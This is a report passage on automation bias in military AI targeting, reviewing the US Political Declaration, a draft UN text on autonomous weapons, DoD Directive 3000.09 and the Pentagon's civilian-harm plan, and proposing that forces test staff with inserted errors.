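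A drop in the number of accepted recommendations is poor evidence that a remedy has worked. Researchers need to count separately how often people accept wrong advice and how often they reject right advice, then weigh each error by the harm it would cause.

### Rules on automation bias

Governments have begun to mention automation bias in their policies. In 2023 the United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Under the declaration, states should train the people who use or approve military AI to understand its capabilities and limits, partly to reduce automation bias. The declaration is not legally binding. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024, according to Kahn and colleagues.

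The declaration's provision on automation bias does not require personnel to experience the software's failures in training, so a state could meet it with a lecture on the software's limits. In the spacecraft experiment, four in five students who had only been warned that the aid could fail and told to cross-check it overlooked the first fault that the aid missed. Among students who had also experienced missed faults in training, fewer than one in five did so.

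A group of government experts at the United Nations has been negotiating on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. Kahn and colleagues quote its provisional text of May 2025, which includes measures to "detect, correct or mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias". This wording is broader than the declaration's because it covers detection and correction as well as training. But the text is still a draft, and "as much as possible" leaves states to judge their own efforts. It also concerns autonomous weapons, whereas people formally chose the target at Minab.

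The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in January 2023, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and to provide an interface that trained operators can readily understand. It also calls for realistic testing. The directive sets no limit on how often operators may accept a wrong identification, and because it applies to weapon systems, it does not clearly cover software that only helps staff compile a target list.

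Human approval is the main safeguard in all of these texts. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The experiments support that warning, since participants in nearly all of them could reject the machine's advice and many still followed it when it was wrong.

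The Pentagon's civilian-harm plan of August 2022 told the armed services and intelligence agencies to review how they train people who analyse images and other intelligence, according to Krebs. The review was part of an effort to reduce cognitive biases. Such a review does not guarantee better training, nor is it evidence that analysts make fewer mistakes.

The plan also depended on staff to carry it out. Hegseth had cut the civilian-harm units, including nearly all of Central Command's team, by the time the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the plan in May 2026.

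An armed force could test its compliance with any of these provisions by inserting known errors into exercises. It might add 50 outdated records to a practice list of 1,000 targets, count how many the staff catch, and repeat the exercise after changing the training or the display. It would also need to count how many valid records the staff wrongly reject. None of these policies sets a minimum share of inserted errors that staff must catch before using the software in war.
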